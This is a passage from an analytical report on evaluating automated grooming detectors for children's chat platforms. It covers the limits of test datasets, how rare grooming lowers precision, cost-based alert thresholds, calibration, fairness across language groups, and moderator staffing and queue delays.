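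In these figures, An and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if it came at a risky message. They treated an alert at any other message in a grooming chat as premature and counted it as an error. The table below gives numbers of chats calculated from their published precision and recall.

| | Two-tier system | Supervised version | SCoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats with an alert at a risky message | 15 | 22 | 59 |
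| Grooming chats with a premature alert | 54 | 47 | 9 |
| Grooming chats with no alert | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal chats with a false alert | 252 | 40 | 56 |
| Latency-weighted F1 if premature alerts are errors | 0.062 | 0.211 | 0.365 |
| Latency-weighted F1 if premature alerts are successes | 0.244 | 0.489 | 0.401 |

The recall figures exclude grooming chats in which the alert was premature. The two-tier system's perfect recall is based on only 15 of the 69 grooming chats, and SCoRL's 0.983 is based on 60, of which it detected 59. Across all 69 chats, SCoRL raised a well-timed alert in 86% and the two-tier system in 22%.

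Much of the tenfold difference in precision also comes from timing. SCoRL reduced false alerts on normal chats from 252 to 56, a factor of 4.5. If every alert about a real groomer counts as correct, regardless of when it comes, precision is 0.548 for SCoRL and 0.215 for the two-tier system. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than tenfold.

### Whether an alert can come too early

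Of the team's two trained versions, SCoRL does better than the supervised one if premature alerts count as errors, but worse if they count as successes. SCoRL raised 37 more well-timed alerts than the supervised version, but it also missed one grooming chat and raised 16 more false alerts on normal chats.

A premature alert may use up staff time without protecting the child. A moderator who opens it may find two people talking about school and music, and would then have little reason to keep it open. There is still a good case for counting the alert as a success, because it identifies a real offender before he introduces sexual subjects, which is what a monitoring system is for.

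An early alert may also be right by luck. Nearly half of the two-tier system's alerts in grooming chats came at messages that belonged to none of the theory's stages, and another 29% came during exchanges of personal information. The classifier may have detected early signs of grooming that the labels don't capture, or something else that happens to distinguish these chats, such as the style of the chat room.

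A fairer test would show moderators only the messages sent before the alert and count the alert as a success if they chose to keep watching or to act. Neither team ran such a test. Until someone does, the supervised version looks like the better choice for a platform whose moderators can put a user on a watch list, and SCoRL looks better for one whose moderators can only act or close the case.

People disagree about which message in a chat is the first grooming message, so Vogt and colleagues chose not to require message labels. Software has also long been worse at locating the lines that reveal grooming than at identifying the offender. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, the competition that made this a standard research problem, included both tasks. The best score was 0.93 for identifying offenders and 0.48 for picking out their most distinctive lines. The two scores weight precision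 and recall differently, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much harder the second task is.

### What the test chats contain

All these results rely on grooming chats from a single source, the Perverted Justice Foundation. Until 2019, its adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms to help convict offenders. Researchers have compiled the chats into three main collections.

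| Collection | Grooming chats | Other chats | Main problem for testing early alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN12 | Short segments | Short segments from public chat rooms and Omegle, a site for talking to strangers | The segments are out of order, so nobody can tell how early an alert came |
| ChatCoder2 | 497 complete chats, 155 with message labels | None | It can't measure false alerts |
| PANC | The 497 complete chats from ChatCoder2 | Segments from PAN12 | The normal chats are short pieces of conversation |

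Vogt and colleagues assembled PANC because researchers could not measure both speed and false alerts with either of the older collections. An and colleagues used its 155 labelled chats, 77 for training, nine for tuning and 69 for testing. With so few test chats, SCoRL's 59 well-timed alerts out of 69 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 92%, allowing for chance alone.

The supposed child in all of these grooming chats was an adult decoy, which affects the timing as well as the language. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, compared 20 chats with volunteer decoys, 20 with real victims and 20 with police officers. The decoy chats averaged 1,425 lines and the victim chats 523. An alert at line 200 would therefore come about 14% of the way through the average decoy chat but 38% of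 the way through the average victim chat. These averages are approximate because lengths varied greatly within each group and some transcripts were incomplete.

The content differed as well. The age gap came up in 95% of the decoy chats but only 35% of the victims' chats, probably because many of the victims already knew the offender. Decoys also pressed offenders to state their intentions because they were collecting evidence. The researchers saw little of this from real children. A detector trained on decoy chats may therefore rely on explicit statements that real conversations often lack.

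Some kinds of offending are almost absent from the Perverted Justice chats. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion and Sexual Extortion?*, searched 622 of them and found that forceful persuasion was rare and extortion never occurred. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that the volunteers could not send images or appear on camera, so offenders who wanted immediate gratification would have moved on. The offenders who remain in the data are mostly those willing to spend time on a conversation. Street (2025) similarly distinguishes offenders who want sexual contact online straight away from those who want a meeting. The published latencies come mainly from the slower group, so they tell us less about the faster offenders, who give a system the fewest messages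 in which to act.

Evidence from real children's chats also suggests that grooming is less orderly and often quicker. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, identified 72 tactics, mainly requests for sexual activity, that followed no fixed order. Kaushik and Hasan found that grooming on Roblox often combined several harmful strategies in a single conversation. On average, SCoRL and the two-tier system both raised their alerts within the first 20% of the conversation. In a chat of 2,000 messages, the alert could still come several hundred messages in.

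The models that Bihani and Rayz tested did worse overall on decoy chats than on real victims' chats, so decoy chats don't necessarily make detectors look better than they are. Because the two kinds of chat differ, results on decoy chats can't be carried over to real children, but that difference doesn't show whether the results would be better or worse.

The normal chats also have gaps. PAN12 includes sexual conversations between consenting adults, which make the test demanding, but most are between strangers. Vogt and colleagues found that their larger model raised alerts on two excerpts that, out of context, could have come from a couple. PANC contains few chats between couples, so it can't show how often such alerts would occur. The language is also dated, since the chats were collected by 2012 and contain no emojis.

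### Long conversations and repeated testing

The difference in length between grooming and normal chats is perhaps the most serious weakness in the evidence. In An and colleagues' test, the grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages and the normal ones 36. The average normal chat therefore ended before filling a 50-message window, while the average grooming chat gave the system about 2,000 further chances to raise a correct alert.

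A system that never clears a conversation tests it again after every message, and each test could raise a false alert, so longer conversations are more likely to trigger one. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per window and false alerts in different windows are independent. The chance of getting through 500 windows without a false alert is then 0.999^500, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one.

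| Windows tested | Chance of at least one false alert |
|---|---|
| 36 | 4% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 2,050 | 87% |

A classifier that looks excellent on short chats could flag most innocent chats that last as long as the grooming chats in the test.

Real windows overlap so much that they are not independent. If one window is judged harmless, the next almost certainly will be too, so false alarms tend to come in runs. The 500 windows cover 549 messages, or about 11 separate blocks of 50. If each block behaved like a single test, the chance of a false alert would be only about 1%. The true figure depends on how closely the results for neighbouring windows match, and the 0.1% alone is not enough to work that out.

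Overlap also weakens the rule that requires five positives out of ten. If the windows were independent and the error rate were 0.1%, five false positives in a given set of ten would occur about once in four trillion sets. But because the windows overlap, whatever misled the classifier in one window is usually still there in the next four.

SCoRL raised false alerts on 56 of the 11,733 normal chats, or about 0.5%. If those alerts arose at a steady rate per message, SCoRL would flag roughly 24% of normal chats that ran to 2,050 messages. The steady rate is a guess, and the real figure could be much lower if a few unusual chats caused most of the errors. But SCoRL's training gives no particular reason to expect a lower figure, because its normal chats averaged only 121 messages and did not train it to go thousands of messages without raising an alert.

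This problem most affects people who talk the most, such as best friends, siblings and teenage couples, but public datasets contain very few of their conversations. A platform can fill that gap by running its detector on complete, innocent chats between its own users that span months. It should report false alerts per 1,000 messages or per user per month, because a rate per conversation means little when one conversation has 36 messages and another has 2,000.

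## Setting the alert threshold

An operator can choose how strong the evidence of grooming must be before the system raises an alert, but not how many conversations on the platform involve grooming. To set the threshold, the operator needs an estimate of how many alerts will be correct and some idea of how serious each kind of mistake is.

### How rarity lowers precision

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a system from its recall *r*, its false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Of all monitored conversations, a share *rb* are grooming and trigger an alert, while a share *f*(1 − *b*) are innocent and trigger one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

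precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If premature alerts count as correct, SCoRL, an early-warning model trained on individual messages, had a recall of 98.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.48%.

On a platform with a million conversations a day, of which we assume 100 involve grooming, SCoRL would raise about 99 correct alerts and 4,770 false ones. That is a precision of 2%, so moderators would open about 49 alerts for every real case.

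The same calculation in odds shows why most alerts from such an accurate detector are false. Before an alert, the odds that a conversation is grooming are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies them by *r*/*f*, which is about 206 for SCoRL, and brings them to roughly 1 to 48. The alert is strong evidence, but grooming is so rare that the conversation is still probably innocent. For half the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly 1/48 of SCoRL's.

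The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate.

| Grooming conversations per million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,860 | 4,730 | 68% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 4,770 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 4,770 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10 | 4,770 | 0.2% | 0.001% |

One published statistic suggests that a base rate of 100 per million may be too high. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send NCMEC about 1,200 reports of potential child exploitation attempts, or fewer than seven a day. If a conversation on Roblox averages 50 messages, that is one report for roughly every 18 million conversations. The true base rate must be higher, because the reports leave out cases that Sentinel missed or Roblox found in other ways, but nobody outside the company can tell how much higher.

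Test results can hide this effect. When An and colleagues kept all 69 grooming chats but only 690 of the normal ones, SCoRL's precision rose from 0.475 to 0.819 (counting premature alerts as errors), although the model hadn't changed. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, also compared four models at base rates from 5% down to 0.05%, and all of them lost precision as the rate fell.

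Small test sets add uncertainty. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, therefore calculates precision from the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate. For SCoRL, those limits are about 92% and 0.62%, which would reduce precision in the million-conversation example from 2% to 1.5%. This precaution matters most when a system makes no errors in a test, because the simple formula then gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a team would need to run its system on about 30,000 innocent chats without a false alert.

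Few companies publish the figures required for these calculations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, describe an exception, a classifier that detects CSAM in images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would almost double precision. At one partner company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags, while at another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These two figures measure different things, and neither is a good guide to precision at another threshold or on another platform.

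### Choosing a threshold from costs

A precision of 2% sounds useless, but whether it is depends on what happens after an alert. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the standard way to derive a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is grooming, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent person and C_FN the cost of leaving a real case alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

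*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The examples below use the cost of one human review as the unit, and set a missed grooming case at 1,000 and a wrongful ban at 500. Both values are invented.

If the platform could only ban a user or do nothing, it should ban once the probability of grooming, *p*, reached 500/1,500, or 33%. It would then ban some users who were twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. Human review makes this unnecessary, because a moderator who is always right prevents both errors. A review costs 1 whether or not the conversation is grooming. Ignoring the conversation costs 1,000*p* on average, so a review is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Banning the user without a review costs 500(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 1 only when *p* exceeds 99.8%. Between those two probabilities, a moderator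 should review the conversation before the platform acts.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used the same reasoning for a system that predicts when a river will be dangerously warm for salmon. They assigned a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. With these penalties, an expert should review any day when the probability of dangerous warmth is between 1% and about 67%. The range is narrower than in the grooming example because the penalties for errors are smaller relative to the penalty for a review.

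A moderator who is still unsure after reading the conversation can also choose a milder measure than a ban, such as pausing contact between the two users. Suppose a pause does 20 units of harm to an innocent pair and prevents 700 of the 1,000 units of harm in a real case. Each step up to a harsher measure then has its own threshold, based on the extra harm it does to innocent people and the extra abuse it prevents.

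| Decision | Calculation | Probability of grooming required |
|---|---|---|
| Review instead of ignoring | 1 / 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Pause contact instead of closing the case | 20 / (20 + 700) | 3% |
| Ban instead of pausing contact | 480 / (480 + 300) | 62% |
| Ban automatically instead of reviewing first | 1 − 1 / 500 | 99.8% |

Having a pause as a milder option raises the threshold for a ban from 33% to 62%, because a pause already prevents most of the harm. A police report can hurt an innocent person far more than a ban can, so judging by harm alone, it needs even stronger evidence, unless it would also protect many other children.

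At least one company adjusts its reporting threshold separately. Roblox (2026) told US Senator Charles Grassley in May that it had changed its threshold for reports to NCMEC to reduce the "noise" of reports that police couldn't act on. It had also begun marking some chat reports as "informational", which helps police decide what to read first. A company can't set this threshold on costs alone, because US law requires it to report enticement once it is aware of it.

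All of these thresholds assume that moderators make no mistakes, but Yu and colleagues also account for moderators' errors. In the grooming example, if moderators decide 1% of cases wrongly, the probability at which a review becomes worthwhile rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If they decide 5% wrongly, it rises to 2.7%, above the 2% precision of SCoRL's alerts. Reviewing all those alerts would then do more harm than good, because moderators would take wrongful action against about 240 innocent people a day to catch 94 offenders. In practice they would probably make fewer mistakes on plainly harmless chats, but a low alert threshold is safe only if moderators very rarely act against innocent people.

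### Pricing a missed child and a false accusation

Nobody knows the right values to use in the formula. One way to test a value is to work backwards from a threshold that seems reasonable. A platform that reviews 49 alerts to find one real case is treating that case as worth at least 49 reviews. Most people would accept many more reviews per case, so a precision of 2% isn't enough reason to reject a system.

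Valuing a missed case very highly also gives strange results. If it is valued at 10,000 times the cost of a review, a review is worthwhile once the probability of grooming reaches 0.01%. That is the assumed base rate in the million-conversation example, so paying people to read every conversation on the platform, with no detector, would just about be worth it. Few users would accept this. The cost of a review has to include the intrusion on the people whose messages a stranger reads, as well as the moderator's wages. If the intrusion is valued at four times the wages, the review threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

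The harm from a missed case is hard to define and measure. A live system tests a conversation again after each message, so not alerting now usually delays the alert by a few messages rather than missing the case. That delay does little harm when two people are discussing music, but enormous harm when one of them is about to send an image or leave to meet the other. A platform could therefore require more evidence early in a conversation and less when harm seems close.

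People also disagree about how to weigh the two errors, and better measurement wouldn't settle that. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that makes a wrongful ban ten times as bad as a missed offender, a platform choosing between a ban and no action should ban only when the probability that the user is an offender is at least 91%. Someone who thinks a missed offender is ten times as bad would set the threshold at 9%. Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and losing a game account is a much smaller harm, so his ratio fits a police report better than a ban. Some people would object to adding the two harms together at all, because those harmed by a false accusation are not the children the system protects.

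A company may also count only its own losses when it sets the threshold. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a language model should pass general moderation decisions to a person. They based the cost of a mistake on the business lost when customers leave, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of that. With those figures, a review is worth its cost only when the model is at least 64% likely to be wrong. These costs may be reasonable for ordinary content moderation, but a platform that used them for grooming would leave most suspicious conversations unread.

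Elkan warns about a subtler mistake, measuring different costs from different baselines. An operator who counts abuse as a cost of not alerting, and preventing the same abuse as a benefit of alerting, counts it twice and will set the threshold too low.

The weights given to misses and false alarms can even change which model is best. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared six general-purpose language models on content that was about half harmful. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. With the two errors weighted equally, OLMo had the lowest total error of the six when no more than 5% of content was harmful. By Hu's formula, if 1 item in 10,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be weighted about 1,900 times as heavily as a false alarm before Qwen became the better of the two. Since no single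 set of weights is clearly right, an operator should calculate the threshold for several and see whether the decision changes.

### Whether a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance

A cost-based threshold is a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. Many scores aren't designed to be probabilities. Sentinel's skewness score, for example, can be 6.9, while a probability can't exceed 1. Even a score between 0 and 1 may not be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event occurs. If a detector is calibrated, 20% of the conversations it scores 0.2 are grooming. A detector can rank conversations perfectly by risk and still give probabilities that are far too high. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* that a fixed cost-based threshold can't guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident.

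Overconfidence is common, and all six of Hu's models were more confident than their accuracy justified, with average gaps of 13 to 37 percentage points. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each probability *p* into log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and divides them by a constant. The best constant for each model ranged from 2.7, which turns a stated 99% into 85%, to 9.0, which turns it into 62%. Scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing how any model ranked the items.

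Developers often train detectors on data with far more grooming than a real platform has, because a model that sees one case in 10,000 learns little about grooming. In SCoRL's training set, 77 of 596 chats (13%) were grooming. A model trained this way gives scores that are too high on a real platform, where grooming is rare. Temperature scaling fitted on a balanced test set doesn't correct this, because it leaves a probability of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature.

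Elkan derived a correction for this. In terms of odds, it is

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of grooming on the platform / odds of grooming in the training data)

For a model trained on equal numbers of grooming and innocent chats, the training odds are 1, so the correction divides the model's odds by 9,999 on the million-conversation platform.

| Model's score | Corrected probability of grooming |
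|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0025% |
| 0.91 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

Even a score of 0.99 means only a 1% chance of grooming. An operator who wanted moderators to review anything with more than a 0.1% chance should set the score threshold at about 0.91. Setting it at 0.001 would send them almost everything.

The correction is valid only if the grooming chats and the innocent chats in the training data each resemble their counterparts on the platform, so that only the proportions differ. Neither condition holds for a detector trained on decoy chats and short exchanges between strangers. Its corrected scores are a first estimate. The platform should check them by grouping recent alerts by score and counting how many in each group its moderators judged to be grooming.

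This check is slow at very low probabilities. Around the 0.1% threshold, 1,000 reviews will turn up one real case on average, and often none. Yu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their river data. Their more elaborate risk estimate ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's confidence alone did, but it led to higher costs, 0.567 a day against 0.416. It had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to an expert, compared with 31% for the simpler rule. A platform with few confirmed cases would do well to start with the simpler method.

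Correcting the scores changes what they mean, but it doesn't make the detector better at separating grooming from ordinary chat. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a model trained on balanced data to detect a type of ocean wave in satellite images, where the true rate was about 5%. Raising the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false positives from 26,472 to 6,193 and raised precision from 19% to 46%, but recall fell from 96% to 82%. More than half of the detections were still wrong, which the paper attributes to the model itself.

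Chehbouni and colleagues tested a grooming detection model trained only on a small, balanced set of public chats. It flagged 24% of innocent conversations at first, and still flagged 9% when they raised its threshold to 0.99. A team with similar results needs a better model or more data.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed number of alerts

With a fixed threshold, the same evidence leads to the same treatment every day, but the number of alerts varies. If the platform's traffic doubles during a school holiday, the 4,870 daily alerts become about 9,740, regardless of how many moderators are available to read them.

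The alternative is to review a fixed number of the highest-scoring conversations each day. This keeps the workload steady, but a child's protection depends on how many other suspicious conversations there are that day. Moderators may never see a case on a busy day that they would have reviewed the day before, and on quiet days they read harmless chats to fill the quota. A small quota also loses much of the detector's recall. If moderators can review only 500 of SCoRL's 4,870 alerts and choose them at random, they will find about 10 of the 100 real cases. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first should find more, but how many more depends on how well the detector ranks real cases above false positives.

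*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that a team that wants to make as many correct decisions as possible with a limited number of reviews should review the cases closest to a probability of 50%. This doesn't suit grooming detection, because it treats false alarms and missed cases as equally bad. Yu and colleagues instead rank cases by how much a review is expected to save, and stop when the expected saving reaches zero, even if some reviews are left over. This seems the better rule for a grooming queue, because the quota becomes a maximum and moderators don't have to read harmless chats to fill it. A live system can't wait until the end of the day to rank conversations, so it would have to keep the queue in order as alerts arrive and let urgent ones move ahead.

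A platform could also set a target for recall and review as many conversations as that takes. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, borrowed this approach from lawyers, who use it to search large collections of documents. Their software ranked comments for review, learned from each batch of decisions and aimed to find 80% of the abusive ones. It cut the cost of review by 20% to 55%. For rare kinds of abuse, however, even the highest-scoring comments were doubtful, and one of their rare examples had a prevalence of 0.19%, which is 19 times the base rate assumed here. They could also tell when they had reached 80% because every comment already had a label, whereas a chat platform doesn't know how many cases it has missed.

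### Separate thresholds for different groups

The same score can correspond to different probabilities of grooming in different groups. A detector trained mostly on English may score ordinary slang in another language as suspicious, or miss grooming in that language. *SITO* therefore measured errors separately in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. If the scores are calibrated differently, setting a separate threshold for each language can make an alert represent the same probability of grooming in all of them.

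A child's age may affect the harm caused by an error as well as the scores. If abuse of a 9-year-old is worse than abuse of a 16-year-old, or the younger child is less able to end the contact, the formula gives a lower threshold for the younger child's conversations. A lower threshold also means that strangers read more innocent chats between young children and the people they talk to.

A detector with the same recall and false-positive rate in every group can't also have the same precision in each if grooming is more common in some groups than others. Suppose SCoRL's recall and false-positive rate are the same in two languages, but grooming occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations in the first and 1 in 50,000 in the second. Its precision is 2% in the first language and 0.4% in the second. To raise precision in the second to 2%, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate there to about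 0.1%, and using a higher threshold to do this would probably make SCoRL miss more grooming.

The operator therefore has to decide which measure should be equal across the two groups. With equal false-positive rates, innocent people in both groups are equally likely to have a moderator read their messages. With equal recall, children in both groups get the same protection. With equal precision, a moderator can give an alert the same weight whichever group it comes from. A single threshold for everyone guarantees none of these, although it looks neutral. Separate thresholds mean that two people with the same score may be treated differently because of the language they speak.

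Some groups are at particular risk of false alerts. Chehbouni and colleagues worry about sex workers, LGBTQ people and people who often date online, whose innocent conversations may be more sexual or intimate than average. They also note that training data often comes from convicted offenders. Because the justice system disproportionately convicts people from some communities, a detector could learn to associate the way those communities speak with abuse.

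One proposal is to limit the false-positive rate to 1% as a first step, but an overall limit can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 5% of users belong to a group with a false-positive rate of 10%, and everyone else has a rate of about 0.5%, the overall rate is still 1%. The platform would have to measure the group separately to find this. That is fairly easy for groups defined by language, which is visible in the messages, but for sexuality or ethnicity the platform would have to collect or guess very private information about its users.

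When setting thresholds for different languages, the most practical starting point is probably to equalize false-positive rates. The platform needs only innocent conversations to measure these rates, and it has plenty. Recall is much harder to compare, because a smaller language may have only a handful of confirmed grooming cases. If an operator raises the threshold in that language to stop false alerts, children who speak it may be much less protected, and the operator would have almost no data to show this.

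## Matching alerts to the moderators available

An alert protects a child only if a moderator opens it in time, so the alert threshold also determines how many moderators a platform has to employ. In the million-conversation example, SCoRL raises about 4,870 alerts a day, 99 of them correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take 812 hours a day, or about eight hours for each real case. With six productive hours in a shift, the platform needs 135 moderators on duty every day, or about 190 employees if each works five days a week.

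The table shows how the total changes, assuming that a higher threshold would cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 85%, and that moderators decide 5% of cases wrongly.

| | Alerts a day | Review hours | Moderators | Hours per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per alert | 4,870 | 812 | 135 | 8 |
| Five minutes per alert | 4,870 | 406 | 68 | 4 |
| Twenty minutes per alert | 4,870 | 1,623 | 271 | 16 |
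| Higher threshold | 1,085 | 181 | 30 | 2 |
| Second review of every alert | 4,870 | 1,623 | 271 | 16 |
| Second review only before action | 4,870 | 867 | 145 | 9 |

The higher threshold needs 105 fewer moderators but misses 14 more real cases a day. Finding those 14 cases with the lower threshold takes another 631 hours, or 45 hours and about 270 reviews each, compared with an average of eight hours per case. An operator willing to do 1,000 reviews to find one real case should still choose the lower threshold, but the average alone wouldn't show how much more work the last few cases take.

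*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes a process in which a network removes content if several reviewers agree that it breaks the rules. Having two moderators read every grooming alert would double the staff, but asking for a second opinion only when the first moderator wants to act would take about nine more people, because it involves only about 240 innocent users and 94 offenders a day. If the second moderators made their mistakes independently of the first, they would let through only 12 of the 240 wrongful actions and wrongly clear about five of the offenders. The real benefit will be smaller, because a conversation that misleads one moderator may well mislead the next.

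### How long a review takes

Ten minutes is a guess, because platforms don't appear to publish handle times for grooming alerts or for child-safety reviews in general. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a median of three minutes between detecting child sexual exploitation and taking final action in the second half of 2025. But that figure includes waiting time and covers images as well as chats. It also leaves out every case that Snap closed without acting, and such cases would be most of the work in a grooming queue.

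General moderators work much faster. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. At that speed, four or five people could get through all 4,870 alerts, but they couldn't read the conversations. The same research found that moderators often choose the items that take the least time. Long private chats are among the slowest items to review in any queue, so a target based on the number of items reviewed gives moderators a reason to avoid them.

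A moderator who reads 200 words a minute can read roughly 400 messages in ten minutes, if messages average five words. At that rate, the 50 messages before an alert take just over a minute, while the average grooming chat in SCoRL's test, which has 2,050 messages, takes 51 minutes. Moderators often need more than the last few messages. *Periodic reporting series on CSEA and sexual extortion* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that they have to review the surrounding conversation and the users' behaviour to confirm grooming.

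The average also depends on how quickly moderators can dismiss harmless chats. If they close each false alert in two minutes and spend an hour on each real case, the total falls from 812 hours to 258, enough work for 43 moderators.

The assumption of six productive hours a day is also uncertain. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for strict limits on moderators' exposure to harmful material and an end to productivity targets for reviewing the worst of it. If such limits left four hours a day for grooming reviews, the platform would need 203 moderators instead of 135. It should budget for the larger team from the start, since tired moderators also make more mistakes.

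### Why a busy queue slows down

The 135 moderators supply 810 hours a day for 812 hours of work, so they would never clear the queue. Even a team with slightly more time than work will have long delays, because alerts arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Moderators who have nothing to do at noon can't save that time for the evening. When many alerts arrive together, the team can clear the backlog only in the time that new alerts leave free. At 99% utilisation, it has a tenth as much free time as at 90%, so the same backlog takes ten times as long to clear.

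For one moderator, the standard formula is

average turnaround = average handle time / (1 − utilisation)

If reviews take ten minutes on average, the average time from an alert arriving to its review being finished is 50 minutes when moderators are busy 80% of the time, 100 minutes at 90% and nearly 17 hours at 99%. These figures assume that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate and that review times vary widely.

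A large team copes better, because each alert can go to whoever is free first. The 812 hours of daily work would keep 33.8 moderators busy around the clock. The next table applies the same assumptions to teams slightly larger than that.

| Moderators reviewing at any time | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Time to clear 1,000 extra alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 99.5% | 53 minutes | 38 days |
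| 35 | 96.6% | 7 minutes | 6 days |
| 36 | 93.9% | 3 minutes | 3 days |
| 38 | 89.0% | 55 seconds | 40 hours |
| 40 | 84.5% | 22 seconds | 27 hours |

Adding two people cuts the wait from 53 minutes to three, and adding another four cuts it by less than three minutes more. Keeping 36 people reviewing at all hours takes 144 moderators a day, nine more than the simple calculation gave. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British regulator Ofcom, gives another reason why the benefit of hiring may diminish. If software already puts the worst cases first, extra moderators mostly work on less harmful ones.

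Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe a simulator that Facebook built to test such changes before making them. It replays past review jobs, including when each one arrived, how long it took, and which reviewers were on shift and qualified to handle it. The team used simulation because Facebook had neither the steady arrivals nor the sufficient staff that the standard formulas assume.

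In one simulated example, managers consider giving a team in Texas an additional queue. The reviewers have 1,660 hours available either way, and the queue raises their work by only 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. But their spare time falls from 59 hours to seven, utilisation rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround becomes seven times as long, at 1,343 seconds instead of 189. The simulated times don't show how quickly Facebook reviews real posts.

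When a child is about to send an image or leave for a meeting, responding in three minutes instead of 22 may allow a moderator to prevent the abuse rather than only report it. eSafety cites research that found grooming in social games took 45 minutes on average and 19 seconds in the fastest case. The team of 34 would take longer than 45 minutes just to open the average alert. No human team can reliably respond within 19 seconds, so only an automatic measure, such as a warning to the child or a pause in contact, could help in the fastest cases.

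### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

*Metrics for Content Moderation*, from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff, advises platforms to balance the number of incoming cases against the number of reviewers available. A fixed alert threshold can't do this because it doesn't change with the length of the queue.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that takes the queue into account. Their work belongs to a field called learning to defer, which studies when software should pass a decision to a person. In their model, software decides whether to keep or remove each post, and a moderator can reverse the decision. The software sends a post for review if

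weight × expected loss per hour × hours the harm would last ≥ number of similar posts waiting

The expected loss is the harm the platform should expect if nobody checks the software's decision. The number of posts waiting stands for the delay that one more review would cause for those posts. The weight sets how much delay the operator will accept to prevent a given loss.

Suppose that grooming does 10 units of harm an hour for 100 hours, and that the software takes no action unless a moderator steps in. An alert with a 2% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 0.02 × 10 × 100, or 20, and one with a 20% chance has an expected loss of 200. With a weight of 0.5, the software sends the weaker alert for review only if at most ten similar alerts are waiting, and the stronger one only if at most 100 are. Moderators therefore read both on a quiet night but only the stronger one during a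 surge.

Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show why a platform can't rely entirely on software or entirely on people. One post arrives every hour, and a moderator needs two hours on average to review it. If the software decides everything, the moderator sits idle. If every post goes to review, the queue grows by one post every two hours, until new posts wait so long that the harm is over before anyone reads them. A fixed threshold for sending posts to review can cause either problem, depending on which posts arrive.

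The researchers compare each policy with an ideal plan that has the same number of moderators. In the worst case, the extra loss from either extreme grows in proportion to how long posts stay harmful. Under their rule, the limit on the extra loss grows only with the square root of that time, so harm that lasts four times as long doubles the limit. They also simulated a team that repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two. Their rule stayed close to the ideal plan, while five simpler policies did much worse. One of those five adjusted to changes in staffing and arrivals but not to the number of posts waiting.

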